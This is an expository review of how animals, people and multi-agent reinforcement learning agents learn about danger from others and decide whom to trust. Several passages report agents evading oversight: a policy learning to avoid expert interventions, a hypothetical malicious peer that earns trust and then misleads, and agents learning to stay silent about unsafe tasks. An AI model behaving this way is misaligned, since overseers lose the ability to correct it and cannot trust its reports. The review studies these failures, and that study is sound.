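Of these features, only skill affected how useful a source's information was in these tasks, and only when the observer learned from the source's choices. A demonstrator's football team or maths score has no effect on which picture brings a shock. Feeling close to someone is not evidence that they are right about a danger, though it may be a reason to help them.

Disregarding people from other groups is probably the most harmful of these biases, because it can make a person ignore a good warning completely. In the earlier example of 1,000 paths, someone who ignored the more accurate peer because that peer supported a different team would lose 2,000 points instead of 690.

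Preferring to learn from one's own group could still be useful elsewhere. Members of the same group often eat the same food and use the same paths, so what harms one is likely to harm another. Turner, Spike and Magrath's model of eavesdropping animals similarly favoured callers whose vulnerability matched the listener's. In an experiment with electric shocks, however, everyone is vulnerable in much the same way.

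These experiments show more about bias than about whether people can recognise an unreliable source. In 2021, Skversky-Blocq and colleagues knew of no experiment on vicarious threat learning that had directly manipulated a demonstrator's credibility, authority or skill. Selbing's experiments on skill measured choices rather than learned fear. A direct test would vary how often demonstrators raised false alarms and measure whether observers learned less from those who raised more.

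The closest thing to such a test is an experiment by Golkar and Olsson on people who had previously had a safe experience in a demonstrator's presence. Karolinska Institutet (2016) reports that this experience counteracted the later spread of fear from the same demonstrator, but not from a different person. This is reasonable if observers keep track of who showed them what, because fear in someone who was calm before might have some other cause, while a second person's fear is new evidence.

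### Trust at first and trust after a surprise

Trust can determine how strongly a report changes an agent's values when the agent first receives it, and how easily later experience corrects those values. An agent can be trusting at one stage and not at the other.

Suppose a mouse learns from another mouse that a food is safe, then eats it and gets sick. Count a safe meal as 1 and sickness as −1. A mouse that gives the report a trust weight of 0.9 starts with a value of 0.9. If it learns from its own meals at a rate of 0.5, one bad meal lowers the value to

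0.9 + 0.5(−1 − 0.9) = −0.05

A second mouse gives the report a weight of 0.5 and learns from its own meals at a rate of 0.1. The value it assigns to the food falls from 0.5 to 0.35 after the first bad meal and takes four bad meals to fall below zero. It trusts the report less at first than the first mouse does, but gets sick more often because of the report.

Slow correction is especially dangerous when an agent has been wrongly told that something is safe. An agent that believes a food is safe will eat it and find out, provided it survives and is willing to learn from the result, whereas an agent that obeys a warning usually doesn't test it.

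Budniok, Callaerts-Vegh and colleagues (2026) studied false reassurance in *Interdependency between oxytocin and dopamine in trust-based learning in mice*. Mice are wary of new foods but come to prefer one that they have smelled on another mouse. The researchers gave mice oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Half an hour later, the mice spent 30 minutes with a demonstrator that had eaten rosemary-flavoured food. Half an hour after the meeting, the researchers injected the mice with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The next day, the mice could choose between rosemary food and basil food, which was new to them.

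After the nausea, the mice should have learned that the demonstrated food was not safe. Control mice no longer preferred it, but mice given only oxytocin still did. Mice given both oxytocin and a drug that depletes dopamine, a brain chemical thought to carry prediction errors, lost the preference. Budniok and colleagues conclude that oxytocin blocks the correction only when dopamine signaling works.

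The comparison with the control mice is weak. The experiment used 72 new mice, but the researchers reused controls from an earlier experiment to reduce the number of animals. Only the oxytocin group had a significant preference for rosemary, but it did not differ significantly from the controls in the share of rosemary food eaten or the time spent near it. The oxytocin mice did eat significantly more rosemary food than the mice given both drugs.

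After seeing the results, the researchers also divided the mice by how long they had spent near the demonstrator. They concluded that the nausea had mainly affected mice with longer contact, but when they tested whether the effects of treatment depended on contact time, they found nothing significant.

The group's earlier work offers some support, since 11 mice given oxytocin also kept preferring the demonstrated food. But a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented the correction in that work too, so the result can't simply mean that more oxytocin produces more trust.

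Other experiments suggest that oxytocin affects the first stage of learning. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Oxytocin receptor signaling in the dorsal lateral septum*, traced the preference for a demonstrated food to a small region deep in the brain. When they suppressed activity there, the preference disappeared. *Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice* reports that the hormone also strengthens fear learned from another mouse's distress. Oxytocin may therefore make mice more responsive to social information in general, whether about safety or danger.

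It is unclear which stage of learning oxytocin changed in Budniok's mice, because they received it before meeting the demonstrator and it may still have been active when they became nauseous about an hour and a half later. It could have strengthened the first lesson, weakened the correction, or both, as Budniok and colleagues propose. Giving the hormone after the meeting but before the nausea would help separate these explanations. If the mice still preferred rosemary the next day, oxytocin must have interfered with the correction, because the first lesson would have ended before the injection.

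## Deep reinforcement learning agents that share data and learn which peers to trust, 2017 to 2026

Tan's hunters each kept a table of a few hundred values, so they could average their policies entry by entry. A deep reinforcement learning agent stores what it has learned in the weights of a neural network, often many thousands of them, and no single weight stands for a particular situation. Two networks that began with different random weights can behave alike even though averaging their weights would produce a useless network. These agents have therefore mostly shared records of their experience, given each other advice, or watched each other act.

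### Pooling every record

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let every agent in a group train on all the others' records. Each agent has one network that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward to expect from a situation. After each action, the agent makes that action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. It does the same for its peers' actions, with one correction.

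The correction is necessary because a peer's record contains actions in the proportions that the peer prefers. Suppose a peer turns left at a junction 80% of the time and the learner does so 20% of the time. The peer's record would show the learner left turns four times as often as its own policy would. Christianos and colleagues therefore multiply each update by an importance weight:

weight = learner's probability of the action / peer's probability of the action

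A left turn in the peer's record counts as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of an ordinary update, and a right turn counts as 0.8/0.2 = 4 ordinary updates.

The researchers tested the method on simulated tasks with rare rewards, such as catching prey and moving shelves around a warehouse. Agents that shared experience needed up to 70% fewer training steps than the alternatives. In the warehouse, a group of N agents began to improve after roughly 1/N of the steps that separate learners needed, which suggests that a peer's experience was about as useful as an agent's own. In the hardest warehouse task, agents that shared experience finished with about 70% more reward than separate learners.

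Shared experience was less useful in a simulated battle from the video game StarCraft, where a victory earned 1 and a defeat −1. The agents learned to run away, which brought their average score to −0.03, compared with −0.13 for agents that learned separately, but they could not win that way. Christianos and colleagues explain that an agent whose teammates haven't yet learned to fight can wrongly conclude that fighting never works. Sharing experience might even spread that conclusion, because every agent also trains on the others' defeats.

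### What a peer's record leaves out

Importance weights correct for how often a peer took each action, but they can't supply the results of actions the peer never took. Suppose a ledge leads left to food worth 10 and straight on to a fall that costs 100. A peer always turns left, so its record shows a reward of 10 every time it steps onto the ledge. A learner that would go straight on 90% of the time can expect

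0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89

If the learner trains on the peer's record and gives each left turn a weight of 0.1, it estimates the ledge's value as 0.1 × 10 = 1. The estimate is still positive because the record contains no falls, so a careful agent's data can make a dangerous place look safe to a careless agent.

Most of the importance weights in the experiments by Christianos and colleagues were between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents behaved similarly. The results are therefore weaker evidence about learning from a peer that behaves very differently.

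### Sharing only the surprises

Deep Q-networks, which use neural networks for Q-learning, don't need importance weights, because the Q-learning rule is the same whichever agent took the action. Even so, indiscriminate sharing has helped them less. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) found that two such agents gained nothing from sharing randomly chosen records, but needed 51% fewer episodes to complete the task with the best selective method.

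In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023), agents share only their most surprising records. Each agent keeps a list of its last 1,500 prediction errors, ignoring their sign. If a new error is among the largest 10%, the agent sends the record that produced it to its peers, which add it to the stored experience they train on.

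In a game called Pursuit, in which several agents must catch a target by approaching it from different sides, total reward rose from 181.4 without sharing to 454.5 when the agents shared selected records. Sharing the same fraction of records at random did not significantly improve reward, and sharing everything did slightly worse than sharing nothing. The agents did best when they shared between 1% and 10% of their records.

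This method tends to pass on records of hazards because serious harm is usually a large surprise. Suppose an agent expects about 1 point per step and is usually wrong by about 0.1. If it falls into a pit and loses 100 points, the error is 101, which easily puts the fall among the 150 largest errors in its list. An agent that shared a random 10% of its records would leave the fall out 90% of the time. In another of the games, where predators tried to tag a team of prey, sharing surprises reduced the prey team's losses partway through training by about 30%, from 719.8 to 506.3.

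The method can even detect some deaths that bring no penalty. If an agent predicts 20 more points when its run ends, the error is 20. If it predicts none, the error is 0 and its peers don't receive the record.

But an agent that has already learned to expect −100 from the pit makes no prediction error when it falls in again, so it does not send that record to a newcomer. So the most experienced agents may be the least likely to share what they know about a danger. Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that the sender's prediction error is only a rough guide to what the receiver could learn, and don't expect it to work between agents with very different roles. They suggest selecting records by the receiver's prediction error instead, although this would require more central coordination.

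### When experience costs drones

Large errors can also come from chance or unstable learning. This matters more when collecting each new record puts a machine at risk. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (Huang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of drones approaching a chemical leak or a wildfire. Drones in more dangerous positions were more likely to be lost, and in the wildfire a drone's speed also affected its risk. Only a few drones in each cluster flew in each round, and others learned from their records.

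Adding learners helped little when the amount of new experience stayed the same. The cluster used more energy, but the learners kept choosing the same high-error records. The number of records in each update mattered more, changing success rates by about 10% to 18%. Favouring records with large errors, instead of choosing records at random, raised success rates by 8% to 15% in the leak task and made them two to five times as high in the wildfire task.

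Huang and colleagues then identified, in retrospect, the records most relevant to the task at each stage of training. In the wildfire task, success was strongly associated with how over-represented these records were among those with large errors (correlation 0.70). In the leak task, the correlation was only 0.37. The most relevant wildfire records were mostly successes and near-successes. Drones that usually fail already have many examples of failure, so another one may teach them little. However, the researchers chose the criteria for relevance, and a correlation does not show that adding such records would have improved the drones' performance.

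*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method, tested on up to 96 real robots, that uses failures to find helpful successes. When a robot fails, a program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches successful runs from the whole fleet for similar moments, typically keeps the ten closest matches, and trains the shared policy on them more often. It never trains the policy to imitate the failed actions.

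On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from about 95 to 118 of 120 trials. The robots had first learned from human experts, and people judged every attempt and reset the equipment. The 79.2% was measured before this stage of training, so some of the improvement probably came from extra practice. The method also needs at least one robot to have succeeded in a similar situation, which may not have happened when a hazard is new.

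### A shared list of catastrophic mistakes

A group can also forbid an action as soon as one member finds it catastrophic. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, gave agents a table of such mistakes, each consisting of a situation and an action. Before an agent acts, the program rules out any action listed for the agent's current situation.

The agents had to cross a grid where lava sometimes covered some of the squares. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. Agents trained by the same method without a table mostly learned not to move, because they kept repeating their mistakes and the penalties made every crossing look bad. The table blocked only specific mistakes, so agents that had one still tried to cross. When ten agents shared a table, they learned the best policy about ten times as fast as when each had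 its own, and made fewer mistakes in total.

The experimenters told the agent immediately and correctly whether an action was catastrophic, just as those who ran the poisonous-berry simulation supplied correct marks for offenders. In reality, a car may be certain to crash several moves before it hits anything, so the last move would be the wrong one to forbid. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the real mistake by working backwards in a simulator, or by having experts investigate, as they do after plane crashes.

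No agent could test a wrong entry, and sharing makes wrong entries more likely to affect every agent. If each of ten agents has a 1% chance of wrongly listing a particular safe action, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them does, and then none of the ten can take that action.

### Letting an expert take the penalties

Agents can also learn from each other without exchanging any data. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) trained novices in a grid world where they could see experts but not the experts' observations, actions or rewards. Agents had to visit three identical-looking goals in a hidden order, which could change from one episode to the next. The first goal an agent visited always earned it 1 point. After that, it earned 1 point for each goal visited in the right order and lost 1.5 for each mistake. Agents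 changed colour from red to blue as they earned points and turned red again after a mistake, so a novice could see how well an expert was doing.

With two goals left to choose from, a random guess loses 0.25 points on average:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25

Guessing would still be worthwhile, because an agent that knows the order can go round the goals many times. But agents trained alone learned to stop after the first goal, and so did ordinary reinforcement learners trained alongside experts.

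The novices did not learn from the experts because each novice's learning depended on its own rewards. A novice that watched an expert but earned nothing had no prediction error to learn from. Ndousse and colleagues added a second task, predicting the next image the novice would see. The novice could then learn from its errors in predicting what the expert would do, even when it earned no reward.

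In most runs with this addition, novices eventually outperformed the experts, but in some they failed to learn the task. The successful novices waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties, then followed the expert once it had found the order. When wrong guesses had no penalty, agents did not learn to rely on experts, which fits Laland's strategy "copy when asocial learning is costly".

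The novices could also become too dependent on the experts. In one run, after about 500,000 episodes, a novice had stopped exploring when no expert was present, and its solo performance had declined. A mix of 75% solo and 25% social training prevented this. Even then, the novice needed another agent that had already learned to take the risk. The experts had learned through penalties that started low and gradually rose, which isn't possible with a hazard that kills.

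### Peer Learning

None of these agents had to decide whether to trust a peer. In *Peer Learning* (2023), Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues returned to the action advice that Nunes and Oliveira had studied, but with deep learners that all started as novices. Each agent practises the same task in its own copy of the environment. At every step, it asks all its peers for advice, then chooses among their suggested actions and its own.

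The choice follows the Boltzmann distribution, a softmax formula in which the probability of following peer j is

P(j) = e^(v_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(v_k/τ)

Here v_j is the agent's trust weight for peer j, the sum covers everyone who made a suggestion, including the agent itself, and τ is a temperature that sets how random the choice is. Suppose the trust weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the agent follows the three suggestions 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, it follows the most trusted one 92% of the time. The temperature can fall during training, so that agents try many advisers early and become more selective later.

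After following peer j, the agent updates its trust by

v_j ← (1 − α)v_j + αω

ω = r + γQ(s′, a′)

The score ω is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value Q of taking the agent's own preferred action a′ in the new situation s′. The agent's own network supplies Q. The researchers set the learning rate α to 0.99, so if the formula is correct as printed, each update keeps only 1% of the old trust. A peer would lose almost all its reputation after one bad suggestion and regain it after one good one.

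Derstroff and colleagues tested two other ways of choosing advice. In the first, agents share a leaderboard that gives each peer a single trust weight based on everyone's experience of its advice, so a newcomer can benefit from what others have already learned about a bad adviser. In the second, an agent judges each suggested action by its own value estimates, no matter who suggested it. This works badly early in training, when an agent may reject expert advice because its estimates are still poor.

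The researchers also tried correcting the score for what the agent could have expected without advice. This advantage correction subtracts the value of the agent's own preferred action:

ω = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent expects 10 points, follows a peer's advice and scores 9. Without the correction, the peer would get a trust score of 9 even though its advice made things worse. Subtracting the expected 10 points changes that trust score to −1. If the agent had expected −5 and scored −3, the peer's corrected trust score would be +2. The correction should therefore stop peers from gaining trust just because agents consulted them in easy situations.

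### Honest peers: little gain from trust

The main experiments used groups of four agents learning to control simulated robots. Derstroff and colleagues compared agents that used all three ways of judging advice, along with the advantage correction, to agents that learned alone and agents that chose among the suggestions at random. They also used a simpler task in which an agent had to reach a goal at the edge of a square room. The table shows the average reward over training.

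| Task | Peer Learning | Randomly chosen advice | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2160 | 1970 | 1558 |
| HalfCheetah | 9014 | 9129 | 9270 |
| Ant | 2459 | 2109 | 2694 |
| Hopper | 2123 | 2483 | 2059 |
| Room, 21 × 21 | 72 | 68 | 46 |
| Room, 27 × 27 | 58 | 69 | 32 |

Peer Learning clearly beat learning alone in Walker2d and in both rooms, but did slightly worse in HalfCheetah and Ant. In three of the six tasks, including the larger room, agents did better by choosing advice at random than by using trust. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

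On a common scale from 0 to 100 for the four robot tasks, agents scored 59.7 alone, 65.0 with randomly chosen advice and 68.2 with the best combination, which used individual trust and the leaderboard without the advantage correction. Random advice accounts for 5.3 of the 8.5 points gained. Most of the benefit may come from trying a wider variety of actions, which would not require knowing who gave the best advice. The correction lowered the score in four of the six combinations tested with and without it. Individual trust alone scored 66.4 without the correction and 62.6 with it, which is worse than random advice.

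Honest peers that start with the same abilities and practise the same task give advice of similar quality, so an agent gains little from learning which of them to trust. In another test, the group had two learners, one expert, and one novice that never improved. The learners soon worked out whose advice was better, and they stopped favouring the expert once another agent had overtaken it.

### One malicious peer

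Derstroff and colleagues also added to the room task an agent that always advised others to move away from the goal. Agents earned a reward only when they reached the goal, so a step in the wrong direction had the same immediate reward as a step in the right one. The methods for judging advice still improved performance substantially, and the group still outperformed agents that learned alone.

The agents could detect the bad advice because the trust score includes the value of the next situation. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step away from it reduces that value by 10%. An agent six steps away can move to a square five steps from the goal, worth 0.59, or follow the malicious peer's advice to a square seven steps away, worth 0.48. Neither move brings an immediate reward, but the second gets a lower trust score. This works only after the agent has learned roughly what the squares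 are worth, so a malicious peer should be hardest to detect early in training.

Learning whom to trust therefore helps more against a hostile peer than in choosing among honest ones. But this adversary always gave bad advice. A more careful one could give good advice until the others trusted it, then mislead them only when it mattered. Chelărescu notes that most research on agents that reward each other assumes they have identical or very similar policies, so competitors have received little attention in that work too.

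### Filtering out unusual updates

In federated learning, agents train separately and send changes to their network weights, instead of raw data, to a central server. They start each round from the same network, so averaging their changes makes sense. The server sends the combined network back to everyone. Huang's drone clusters used ordinary averaging, which gives a single faulty agent a lot of influence. Suppose ten of eleven agents want to raise a weight by 0.1 and the eleventh, which is faulty, sends −10. The average is

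(10 × 0.1 − 10)/11 = −0.82

so the weight moves sharply in the wrong direction. The server can avoid this by discarding the most extreme changes to each weight before averaging the rest. In the simplest version, it discards everything except the middle value, or median, which here is 0.1.

If fewer than half the agents are faulty, the median always falls within the range of the honest agents' values. With eleven agents, for example, the median is the sixth highest value, so at least six agents would have to send higher values to push it above every honest one, and at most five are faulty. For the same reason, faulty agents can't push it below every honest value. This holds even if the faulty agents cooperate and know what everyone else will send, but the honest agents' values may still be wrong.

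The same rule can discard a true warning. Suppose the eleventh agent is working correctly and is the only one that has met a rare hazard, and its change of −10 would teach the network to avoid that hazard. The median is still 0.1, so the group learns nothing about the hazard. To move the median below 0.1, at least six agents would have to meet the hazard in the same round. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, this happens about three times in 100 million rounds. The server can't tell from the updates alone whether an outlying agent is reporting a real hazard, so a filter that ignores false updates from any minority also ignores true ones.

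Haider and Mason (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination*, take safety into account when combining updates, but do not discard outliers. They give agent i a weight proportional to

R_i − αV_i

where R_i is its reward, V_i is its estimated violation of safety limits, and α here sets the size of the penalty. With α = 1, an agent with a reward of 10 and no violations gets five times the weight of one with the same reward and a violation of 8. In simulations of local power networks, this substantially reduced violations and increased reward compared with plain averaging.

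This rule works well when violations indicate a bad policy. But an agent that has just discovered a new hazard may also have low reward and a serious violation, and the rule would then give its update less weight just when the group most needed it. A server could avoid this by collecting reports of new hazards separately from updates, so that an agent's poor score does not reduce the weight given to its warning.

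### How a true warning can lower trust

Peer Learning's trust rule suits advice such as "turn left", because the agent can follow it and see what happens. It suits warnings less well. In the earlier example, 2% of the 1,000 paths were dangerous. If turning back scores 0, walking a safe path scores 5 and meeting the hazard scores −100, an agent that obeys a warning scores 0 whether the warning was true or false.

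The advantage correction makes this worse. If the agent ignored all warnings, walking would score 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9 on average. An agent that has learned this value gives every warning it obeys a corrected score of 0 − 2.9 = −2.9, even if the warning saved its life.

An accurate peer can make its own warnings look even worse, because keeping the agent off dangerous paths makes the agent think the paths are safer. An agent that always obeys the 90%/10% peer gets hurt on only two of the 884 paths it walks, so it estimates that walking is worth about 4.8 and gives each warning a score of about −4.8.

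If the agent ignores the warning and gets hurt, the peer still gains no trust, because in Derstroff and colleagues' method the agent updates its trust only in the peer whose advice it followed. The agent might learn from the injury to avoid the path, but not that the peer was right.

With the trust rule, the agent can learn something about a peer if it treats the peer's silence as advice to keep walking. If a different peer gave the same number of warnings at random, the agent would get hurt about 18 times in 1,000 paths instead of twice. It could eventually tell the two peers apart, but only by getting hurt on paths they had failed to warn it about. Derstroff and colleagues did not test warnings about rare hazards, so these calculations only predict what their rule would do.

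### Deliberate checks

The most direct remedy is for the agent to deliberately ignore some warnings and see whether it gets injured. About 15.5% of the accurate peer's warnings are true, compared with 2% for a peer that warns at random. An agent that ignores 20 warnings has about a 3% chance of escaping injury every time if they came from the accurate peer and a 67% chance if they came from the random one, so 20 checks are fairly informative. With the accurate peer, these checks lower the agent's total score by about 226 points. The agent would recover those points over the next 170 or so paths by obeying the peer's warnings instead of ignoring them all.

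The checks would also cause about three injuries. If 20 agents shared the checks, no agent would have to take more than one risk, but the expected number of injuries would be the same. If the hazard is fatal, the group needs a safer way to check, such as a remote sensor or the kind of simulator that Shperberg and colleagues suggest for investigating mistakes.

Checks remain useful after a peer has earned trust. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models people who use AI systems and the developers who make them, and defines trust as checking less often. One kind of user checks every time until it has seen a set number of good results in a row, then checks only occasionally. If it needs three good results and then checks 10% of the time, it makes about 13 checks in 100 rounds instead of 100. If the results then got worse, the user would take ten rounds on average to check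 again.

In the model, safe systems become widespread when the penalty for making an unsafe one exceeds the extra cost of making a safe one, and users can afford to keep checking occasionally. If users trust developers without ever checking, developers can profit from unsafe systems. A group of learning agents would also need some way to penalise false warnings, or a peer that benefits from keeping others away would have little reason to stop. But checking a warning can mean entering the hazard, whereas a check in the model only costs a fee.

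### Independent reports

An agent can also ask another peer before taking the risk. If two independent peers are each as accurate as the 90%/10% peer, warnings from both raise the chance of danger to 62%, compared with 15.5% after a warning from one. Weak peers can also be useful together, because if three 60%/40% peers independently warn about the same path, the ratio of true to false warning rates rises from 1.5 to 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, above the 2.45 needed to make warnings worth obeying.

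These calculations fail if the peers are not independent. If the second peer only repeats the first, its warning adds nothing. Agents that pool all their records or use the same network may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The methods that spread experience most efficiently may therefore leave the group with fewer independent sources of warnings.

Shared networks can also make agents stay silent. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studied teams that earned a reward for completing tasks, including unsafe ones. Any witness could stop a task by reporting it, but the whole team then lost the reward. Random audits fined agents that stayed silent about unsafe tasks.

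Suppose a task is worth 1, has four witnesses, and the expected fines for silence add up to 1.5. If all four witnesses stay silent with the same probability p, the team's expected reward is

J(p) = p⁴ − 1.5p

The team does better if every agent reports (a reward of 0) than if every agent stays silent (−0.5). But if silent agents start to report just 1% of the time, the reward falls to 0.99⁴ − 1.5 × 0.99 = −0.52. Any one report stops the task, so the team loses about 4% of the task's reward, and it avoids only 1% of the fines. Because small steps from silence towards reporting lower the reward, the agents learn to report only if their probability of silence starts below about 72%.

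Casheekar and Tangirala compared two ways of dividing agents among networks, starting with teams that had already learned to stay silent. The share of unsafe tasks completed was 34 percentage points lower when the witnesses of each task were in different networks than when agents were grouped at random. Still, only 9 of the 48 runs with separated witnesses almost eliminated unsafe tasks while completing at least 90% of legitimate ones. When all agents shared a single network, none of the 48 runs met this standard if agents acted independently, but all 48 did if a single random draw decided what every agent would do. Separate networks are therefore not the only way to end the silence, although agents that all act on the same draw provide only one opinion between them.

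The experiment assumed that auditors could verify whether a task was unsafe, and it penalised agents only for staying silent. It is therefore better evidence about how to get agents to report than about how to recognise their false alarms.

### Records of past accuracy

Checks and independent reports are more useful if agents remember the results. A single trust weight cannot distinguish a peer that misses hazards from one that raises too many false alarms. A better record would count, for each peer, how many of its checked warnings were true and how many hazards it failed to mention. Warnings that agents followed without checking would count as neither correct nor wrong. Agents could also keep separate records for different kinds of hazard, as Nunes and Oliveira suggested for advice.

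Peer Learning could collect some of this information with a small change. After ignoring a warning, an agent could raise its trust in every peer that had warned it if it got hurt, and lower that trust if it didn't. The Boltzmann choice already makes agents ignore some advice at random, so these tests would need no extra rule. However, agents would also ignore some warnings about fatal dangers, unless they checked those with a simulator or a sensor.

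A shared leaderboard would let agents combine their checks, so ten agents that had each made two checks could all use the results of 20. The malicious peer in the experiment by Derstroff and colleagues gave bad advice, but with a leaderboard it could also have reported false results about honest peers. Agents could protect themselves by giving more weight to their own checks, though they would then learn more slowly whom to trust and get hurt more often in the meantime.

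## Fear learned from a demonstrator as an internal penalty, 2024 to 2026

A group that keeps records of its injuries can learn only from the injuries in them. Rodney Sanchez, Ferat Sahin, Alexander Ororbia and Jamison Heard of the Rochester Institute of Technology have worked on agents that can die without losing any reward. Their agents receive examples of danger before they start to learn. Whenever their situation begins to resemble those examples, they penalise themselves with a negative intrinsic reward, meaning one that the agent generates itself.

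### Why an agent may learn nothing from dying

The group's main test is Sidewalk, a simulated street scene. According to Farama Foundation's *Sidewalk*, the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earns a reward only when it reaches an object on the sidewalk. The reward is 1 − 0.2 × (steps taken / maximum steps), so an agent that reaches the object in 75 steps, with a limit of 150, earns 0.9. Stepping into the street ends the run without a penalty, which makes it a non-descriptive terminal condition.

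*ReBound* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, gives the value that a Q-learning agent aims for when a collision can end the run:

target = r + γ(1 − c)V

The terms r, γ and V mean the same as in the rule for Tan's hunters, and c is 1 if the agent has just collided and 0 otherwise. A collision therefore removes all future value from the target.

An agent that has never reached the object in Sidewalk values every action at 0. The target is 0 for a step into the street and 0 + γ × 0 = 0 for a safe step. Neither step produces a prediction error, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one.

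An agent that expects future reward loses it by dying, so it can learn to avoid dying even without a penalty. In an experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a run, but being stopped carried no penalty. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, to the point that its success at the task collapsed.

### From single images to short sequences

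Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already given agents an internal fear penalty. A separate network estimates the probability F that a situation will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, and the agent learns from the target

r + V − λF

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The network keeps dangerous and safe examples in separate stores, so it doesn't forget the dangers as the Pong program did. In the video game Asteroids, agents with this penalty scored higher and lost fewer lives. But they learned the fear from their own catastrophes, which is no use if the first one is fatal.

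In *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sanchez, Sahin and Heard specified what an agent should fear. They showed single images of situations to avoid, along with other images for comparison, to a memory-augmented neural network, which stores what it has seen and looks it up by similarity. The agent then received a larger penalty the more its view resembled the feared images. The images came from an empty room in a simple grid world, and the researchers tested the agents in four other grid worlds, some with lava or moving obstacles.

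Networks that had learned their training images perfectly often failed in the new worlds. In the world with moving obstacles, networks with accuracies between 68% and 95% made the agent avoid the feared situations, but one with 100% accuracy did not. Sanchez and colleagues think it had learned details specific to the empty room. In another world, a network with 54% accuracy produced avoidance. That is barely better than guessing between two equally common kinds of image, so the network can't have learned much about the danger. An agent's avoidance is therefore weak evidence that it has recognised a danger.

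A single image also can't show whether the agent is heading towards the danger or merely has it in view. A self-driving car that fled from the sight of other cars would be useless. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, therefore used sequences of three images. To make a dangerous example in Sidewalk, they started an agent in a safe spot and moved it towards the street within three actions. For a safe example, they started it in a random spot and moved it in any other direction. They made 38 examples of each kind.

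### The 2026 method step by step

The group's 2026 version, which it calls vicarious conditioning, follows Bandura's four steps of attention, retention, reproduction and reinforcement.

For attention, a neural network reads a short sequence of the demonstrator's observations and compresses it into a list of numbers, called an encoding. The network doesn't need the demonstrator's actions, policy or reward function, so the demonstrator could have different controls from the learner.

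For retention, the network stores the encodings in its memory and learns to classify each sequence as a good or bad episode by the sign of a single number, v. In 2026 the group used 26 examples of each kind. After this training, the program freezes the network, so the agent's later experience cannot change it.

The agent then begins to act, and at every step the network compares the agent's latest observations with its memory and estimates the probability p that they match each kind of demonstration. The group calls this reproduction, although when the demonstration shows a hazard, the agent only checks whether it has begun to repeat the demonstrator's mistake.

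For reinforcement, the program adds the remembered value to the reward from the environment:

combined reward = r + α Σ v p

The sum includes only the kinds of demonstration for which p is above a confidence threshold θ, and α sets the weight of the remembered values. Suppose v is −1 for danger, α is 1 and θ is 0.6. If the network is 70% confident that the agent is repeating a dangerous sequence, the agent receives a penalty of 0.7. If it is 50% confident, the agent receives no penalty.

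The agent learns from the combined reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. It can therefore learn to turn away from the street before ever stepping into it.

A demonstrator that dies in Sidewalk receives no penalty, so it has no bad reward to report. The experimenters supplied the value v themselves by labelling the sequences they knew led to the street, much as Lindström, Selbing and Olsson chose to count an observed death as −1000. The method shows how an agent can use such a label but doesn't explain how a group of agents would produce one.

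### Trust that never varies

The 2026 method also includes a trust weight k for the demonstrator. At step t of a demonstration that ends at step T, the communicated value becomes

k · γ^(T−t) · v

If a demonstration ends in a death with v = −1 and γ is 0.99, the value two steps before the end is −0.98 when the demonstrator is fully trusted (k = 1) and −0.49 when it is half trusted (k = 0.5).

In 2025 the group wrote the trust weight as κ and let it vary between situations, so a peer could be reliable about traffic but not about ice. Sanchez and colleagues suggested that it might depend on how useful the peer's information had been or on something more abstract, such as agreeableness. Past usefulness is the better guide, since an agreeable peer can be wrong about the street. They avoided the choice in their experiments by treating the demonstrator as a parent whom the young learner trusts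 completely. Both the 2025 and 2026 experiments fixed trust at 1, so neither tested a lower value.

The formula for the combined reward omits the trust weight, k. This makes no difference when k is 1, but the formula doesn't show how a lower k would change the reward. The most obvious way to include k is to multiply it by v, the network's confidence that an action matches a dangerous demonstration. Suppose a shortcut has a reward of 0.6 and v is 0.9. With full trust (k = 1), the agent's combined reward for taking it is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. With k = 0.5, it is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, so the shortcut becomes worthwhile.

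In Sidewalk, however, the same change would do very little. The agents almost never earned the task reward, so they learned almost entirely from the penalty. Halving every penalty doesn't change which behaviour has the smallest total penalty, so an agent that half trusted its demonstrator should avoid the same places as one that trusted it fully. Trust can change what an agent does only when the agent has to weigh the warning against something else, such as a reward or another peer's report.

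### Longer lives on the sidewalk

The table shows how many steps agents survived in Sidewalk, out of a maximum of 150. Each figure is an average over five runs. The 2025 figures cover all 1,000 episodes of training, and the 2026 figures cover the last 200.

| Internal penalty | Steps survived, 2025 | Steps survived, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.06 | 116.88 |
| Single images, no threshold | 60.81 | 44.30 |
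| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.70 | 126.38 |
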